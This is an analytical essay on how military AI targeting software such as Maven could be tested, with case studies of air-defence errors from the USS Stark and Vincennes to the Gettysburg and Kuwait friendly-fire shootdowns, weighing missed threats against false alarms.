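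Very low error rates are harder to establish, but running software in the background can help. For months, the Navy could have a new version classify every aircraft a ship meets, disconnected from the weapons, and compare the labels with what each aircraft turned out to be. This would test the software in real weather and on aircraft with faulty transponders or unusual flight paths. Few of the aircraft would be real attackers, so the Navy would still need test missiles to measure how often the software misses an attack.

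To check whether error rates measured in tests hold in combat, units would have to keep data from their missions. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the Navy used to wipe the hard drives on its submarine-hunting planes after every mission, until Maven's developers persuaded it to let them collect the recordings.

A separate team should play the enemy and be free to change its decoys and camouflage after seeing what the software gets wrong. The test should also include the crew, the real display and the real deadline.

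The military has a good reason not to publish all its test results. If a published table showed that Maven fails in snow, an enemy could wait for snow to move its tanks. The Pentagon could give the detailed results to Congress and independent testers, and publish only the number of trials, the broad range of conditions and whether each version passed.

Strike records could show whether test results hold in combat. For each strike, the military would need to record whether AI helped, which version it used, how long people reviewed the target and what investigators later found. At the 2026 rate of strikes in Somalia, collecting records of 600 strikes with AI and 600 without would take more than a decade. The war with Iran, with more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, could have supplied enough cases much sooner, provided that investigators compared similar targets under similar rules. But the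 Pentagon has scrapped a records database, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

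## What missed threats and false alarms have cost in air defence

Fatal mistakes in air defence often lead to official inquiries that reconstruct what the sensors recorded, what the crew believed and how much time was left. The best-known pair of such mistakes happened in the Persian Gulf within 14 months of each other. In 1987 an American frigate failed to counter an attack, and in 1988 an American cruiser shot down an airliner.

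### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, said its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian ship. If so, the sailors died because the pilot misidentified the frigate (a false positive) and its crew failed to recognize the threat (a false negative).

The crew had plenty of warning, because an American radar aircraft had followed the jet for about an hour and passed its position to the ship. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, the crew expected the jet to fly past, as Iraqi jets hunting Iranian tankers usually did. The jet turned towards the Stark about four minutes before the first missile struck, but nobody on watch noticed the turn. The Phalanx gun stayed on standby, and a lookout saw the first missile only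 seconds before it hit.

Sharp concluded that the rules of engagement had allowed the ship to defend itself without waiting to be hit. Four minutes was also enough time to take steps that could not have hurt a friendly pilot, such as calling the jet sooner, preparing chaff, and turning the ship so that its superstructure did not block its weapons radar.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack.

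The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the sensor data recorded by the ship's Aegis system with what the crew remembered and reported.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by members of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots and rising |
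| IFF reply | A civilian code | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |

Fogarty blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected. The display also made the mistake easier, because it showed altitude as a number, so the operator had to compare successive readings to tell a climb from a descent. The Navy's later stress research programme tested a display that plotted each track's history. The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the IFF cursor on the airport after the airliner took off.

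The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 away, which added roughly a minute and a half at the recorded speed. The extra time did not help because he kept hearing that the aircraft was descending, and nobody compared those reports with the altitude readings.

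### Whether the Stark made captains quicker to fire

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy put more emphasis on firing first at aircraft that showed hostile intent. The Stark's captain had also lost his command and received a reprimand for failing to defend the ship. Every captain in the Gulf knew this, and it probably made some of them quicker to fire.

However, the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same airliner under the same rules and judged it was not a threat. He considered its course, the lack of any fighter radar signal and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so its captain had an easier decision. Even so, his judgement shows that the rules introduced after the attack on the Stark did not compel a captain to fire.

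A lower threshold for firing only partly explains the Vincennes incident. Even a cautious captain might have fired at an F-14 that was descending at speed, ignoring radio calls and sending a military code. The aircraft was in fact climbing and sending a civilian code, and the captain would have had much less reason to fire if he had known this. The Stark incident may also have made the crew more likely to see an attack in ambiguous data, but two incidents are too few to separate this effect from that of the gun battle.

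The Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down the airliner, so captains who compared the two cases may have concluded that holding fire was the greater risk to their careers. That comparison looks different now, because the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets in December 2024 and the Navy relieved its captain a month later.

### Ukraine International flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq with ballistic missiles a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

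Iran's civil accident report describes a longer sequence, though the first launch still came less than a minute after the first detection. It found that the unit had not realigned its radar after moving, so every bearing was wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an aircraft climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from the southwest. The operator reported the target, but the message never reached the command centre, and he fired without the approval his orders required. The second missile followed about 30 seconds after the first.

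Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, carried out its own forensic review. It found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but said Iran had not provided evidence to support its account of the misaligned radar. The exact sequence of events is therefore less certain than in the Vincennes case, for which recordings exist.

Even if the operator had only ten seconds, officials had hours in which to ground civilian flights. Iran left its civilian airspace open on a night when it expected cruise missiles, and several airliners had already taken off that morning. Grounding flights until the alert ended could have prevented the deaths, though it would have delayed some passengers.

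### The drone at Tower 22

On January 28, 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. Early press reports said the base had confused it with an American drone returning at about the same time. If so, the failure was one of identification, and a crew held fire to protect one of its own aircraft.

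A preliminary military assessment, which The Washington Post reported within days, found instead that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect. It also noted that the outpost relied mainly on electronic jamming and had no weapon suited to shooting down such a drone. This assessment deserves more weight than the first reports but, because it was preliminary, less than the full inquiries into the two Gulf incidents.

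A better IFF system would prevent confusion between two drones, but it would not help against a drone that nobody had detected. Lack of time to decide was probably not the main difficulty. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than three minutes to cover 10 km, so detecting it at that distance would leave enough time to wake people and send them to a bunker.

### How the Gettysburg came to fire on its own jets

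The USS Gettysburg had far better equipment than the Vincennes. Its modernised Aegis system combined data from many sensors. Soon after the shootdown, TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* said this made the event "all the more puzzling". The Navy's investigation later found that much of this equipment was working badly. The table is based on the account in Marine Corps Times, with details from other reports on the investigation.

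| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Preceding 45 days | The cruiser spends only seven days with the carrier's strike group |
| Preceding weeks | IFF and the Link 16 data link, which shares tracks among ships and aircraft, fail repeatedly |
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier launches strikes on Yemen, which the Gettysburg did not help to plan |
| 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and some strike jets switch to hunting drones and missiles |
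| Shortly before 11:25 p.m. | The jets return, and the cruiser's system tags them as "unknown" |
| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires at two jets and destroys one |
| Next few minutes | The strike group's battle watch captain does not order a halt for almost five minutes |

Other sources of evidence were also weak at the time. According to The War Zone, the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had problems. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing over. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they had no reason to expect the two jets.

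The IFF fault made a missing reply much weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose that a track has a 10 percent chance of being a missile and is otherwise a friendly jet, and that a working IFF system fails to get a reply from one friendly jet in 100. A missile never replies, so a missing reply raises the chance of a missile to 92 percent. If the system fails with half of all friendly jets, a missing reply raises the chance to only 18 percent. A crew that does not know about the fault will still act as if the chance were 92 percent.

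The same fault affected other ships. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem was "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Yet U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only human causes: too little training together, too little cohesion in the strike group, and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a bad decision strongly enough. The Aviationist also reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the IFF malfunction. The human failures were real, but the amount spent on repairs suggests that the Navy considers the software faults serious too.

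Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. They found that he had too little grasp of the situation and that the information available to him, taken together, did not justify firing. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. That criticism is fair to anyone who knew about the earlier failures, but less fair to the sailors on watch, who did not know about the latest one.

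More practice together might have exposed the faults earlier. A planned ten-day exercise for the whole strike group shrank to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships. One official said the group never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

The second missile left about a minute after the first, so an order to stop within that minute might have kept the ship from firing at the second jet, whose crew narrowly escaped. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The War Zone reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This is compatible with the finding that no order came for almost five minutes, because a warning from a pilot or a colleague on the radio is not an order from the officer in charge.

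### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the third day of the 2026 war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said the shootdowns happened during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

No official finding on the cause appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without explaining why. In late September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) also reported that public information had not fully explained the misidentification.

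Press reports suggest that another aircraft, rather than a ground battery, shot down the jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles, one at each jet. If the sources are right, one mistaken belief probably led to all three losses, so the losses should not count as three independent errors.

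It is unclear whether the F-15Es were sending IFF codes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former fighter pilot said that a defending pilot who gets no friendly reply should go and look at the aircraft. He inferred from the crews' survival that the missiles were probably small heat-seekers fired from behind. Such missiles have a fairly short range, so the Kuwaiti pilot, flying at about seven in the morning, may have been close enough to identify the aircraft by eye.

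The Kuwaitis did have reason to expect attackers. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) describes an interview on Iranian state television in which three pilots said they had bombed an American base in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5 fighters, and claimed that their raid had caused the confusion. Their faces were hidden and Iran has an interest in the story, but CENTCOM had also mentioned Iranian aircraft. A fighter over Kuwait that morning was therefore more likely to be hostile than on an ordinary day.

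In a later case, on December 4, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that CENTCOM's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after Iranian drone and missile attacks. It is not yet clear whether anything hit the jet.

### How often time was the cause

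| Case | Time available | Identity signal | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | About 4 minutes after the jet turned | The crew already knew that the jet was Iraqi | An alarm when a tracked jet turns towards the ship |
| Vincennes | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The ship received a civilian code, but an operator reported a military one | A display that shows whether a track is climbing |
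| Flight 752 | 10 seconds, or up to a minute | The airliner's transponder was working | An automatic alignment check, live civilian flight data and closed airspace |
| Tower 22 | Probably none, because nobody detected the drone | Probably irrelevant | Sensors able to detect low, small drones |
| Gettysburg | Weeks to repair the IFF, about a minute between the shots | The cruiser's IFF system was failing | A warning on the display that IFF was unreliable |
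| Kuwait | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown until investigators publish their findings |

Flight 752 is the only one of these cases in which officials said the decision time was a few seconds, and even there a misaligned radar and a lost message had already misled the operator. Time pressure clearly made things worse on the Vincennes, where officers had little chance to check one another's reports, but the captain took an extra minute and a half and still did not learn that the aircraft was climbing. The crew of the Stark had enough time but did not realise they needed to use it.

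Missing identity signals were less common in these incidents than accounts of them suggest. A missing signal was central in the Gettysburg case and when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. But both airliners were transmitting, and their losses account for nearly all of the deaths. A more reliable transponder would have made no difference to the 466 people aboard them, but a better way of getting its signal to the person deciding whether to fire might have saved them.

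Better software could probably have changed the outcome on the Stark, the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. The alarm for the Stark would have needed only a simple rule about a track's course, and the display for the Vincennes only altitude data that the ship already had. The Gettysburg's software would have had to detect its own fault, which it could have done by comparing the IFF replies the cruiser received with those received by other ships, as long as the data link was working. Each of these changes would help a crew notice a problem sooner or understand the evidence it already has, without requiring a machine that decides faster than a person.

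Software is less certain to help where an organisation ignores warnings from its equipment. The strike group had weeks of IFF and Link 16 failures to learn from. An extra warning light might also have been ignored unless someone had the authority to stop the ship from using a missing IFF reply as grounds to fire.

### Which error did more harm

The misses in these cases killed 40 people, and the false positives killed 466, all on two airliners. The Gettysburg and Kuwait shootdowns, also false positives, killed nobody, and a miss that let a missile sink an aircraft carrier could kill thousands. These totals therefore don't show that false positives are generally worse.

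The cases show that no single ratio between the two harms suits every track. Suppose a missed threat would kill 37 people, as on the Stark. If the track might instead be a harmless fighter with two people on board, firing reduces expected deaths only when the probability of a threat is above about 5 percent. If it might be an airliner with 290 people, that threshold rises to 89 percent.

A small chance that a track is an airliner can therefore reverse the decision. Suppose a track has a 10 percent chance of being a missile and is otherwise a friendly fighter. The expected number of deaths is 3.7 from holding fire and 1.8 from firing, so firing looks better, although the law and any sensible commander would demand more evidence. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the track is an airliner, leaving 88 percent for a fighter, the expected deaths from firing rise to about 7.6. A display that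 shows only "missile, 10 percent" would hide this difference. The risk of hitting an airliner also explains why closing the airspace is so valuable, since a crew that can rule out airliners risks far fewer lives by firing.

### The cases that nobody investigates

These inquiries cannot show how often crews make either error. When a crew shoots down a real missile or correctly leaves an airliner alone, there is usually nothing to investigate. The decision on the Sides is well known only because the Vincennes fired at the same aircraft.

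Errors that do no damage also tend to get less attention. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea after failing to identify it. Both missed because of technical faults. The crew's mistake would have been the same if the missiles had hit the drone, but the incident would probably be much better known.

Marine Corps Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg incident. That count is a reasonable starting point for estimating the rate of missed threats, but the rate of false alarms depends on how many friendly and civilian aircraft the ships encountered, which the count does not include. Even with that number, one shootdown would be weak evidence of the underlying risk. If shootdowns happen independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run average over the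 same period runs from about 0.03 to 5.6.

The Navy could learn much more from its own recordings. The Aegis recordings from 1988 showed that the airliner was climbing. Analysts could search newer recordings for every track that a crew first called hostile or unknown and later found to be friendly, and for every missile that a crew recognised late. This would give them hundreds of near misses to study, along with the correct decisions made under the same conditions.
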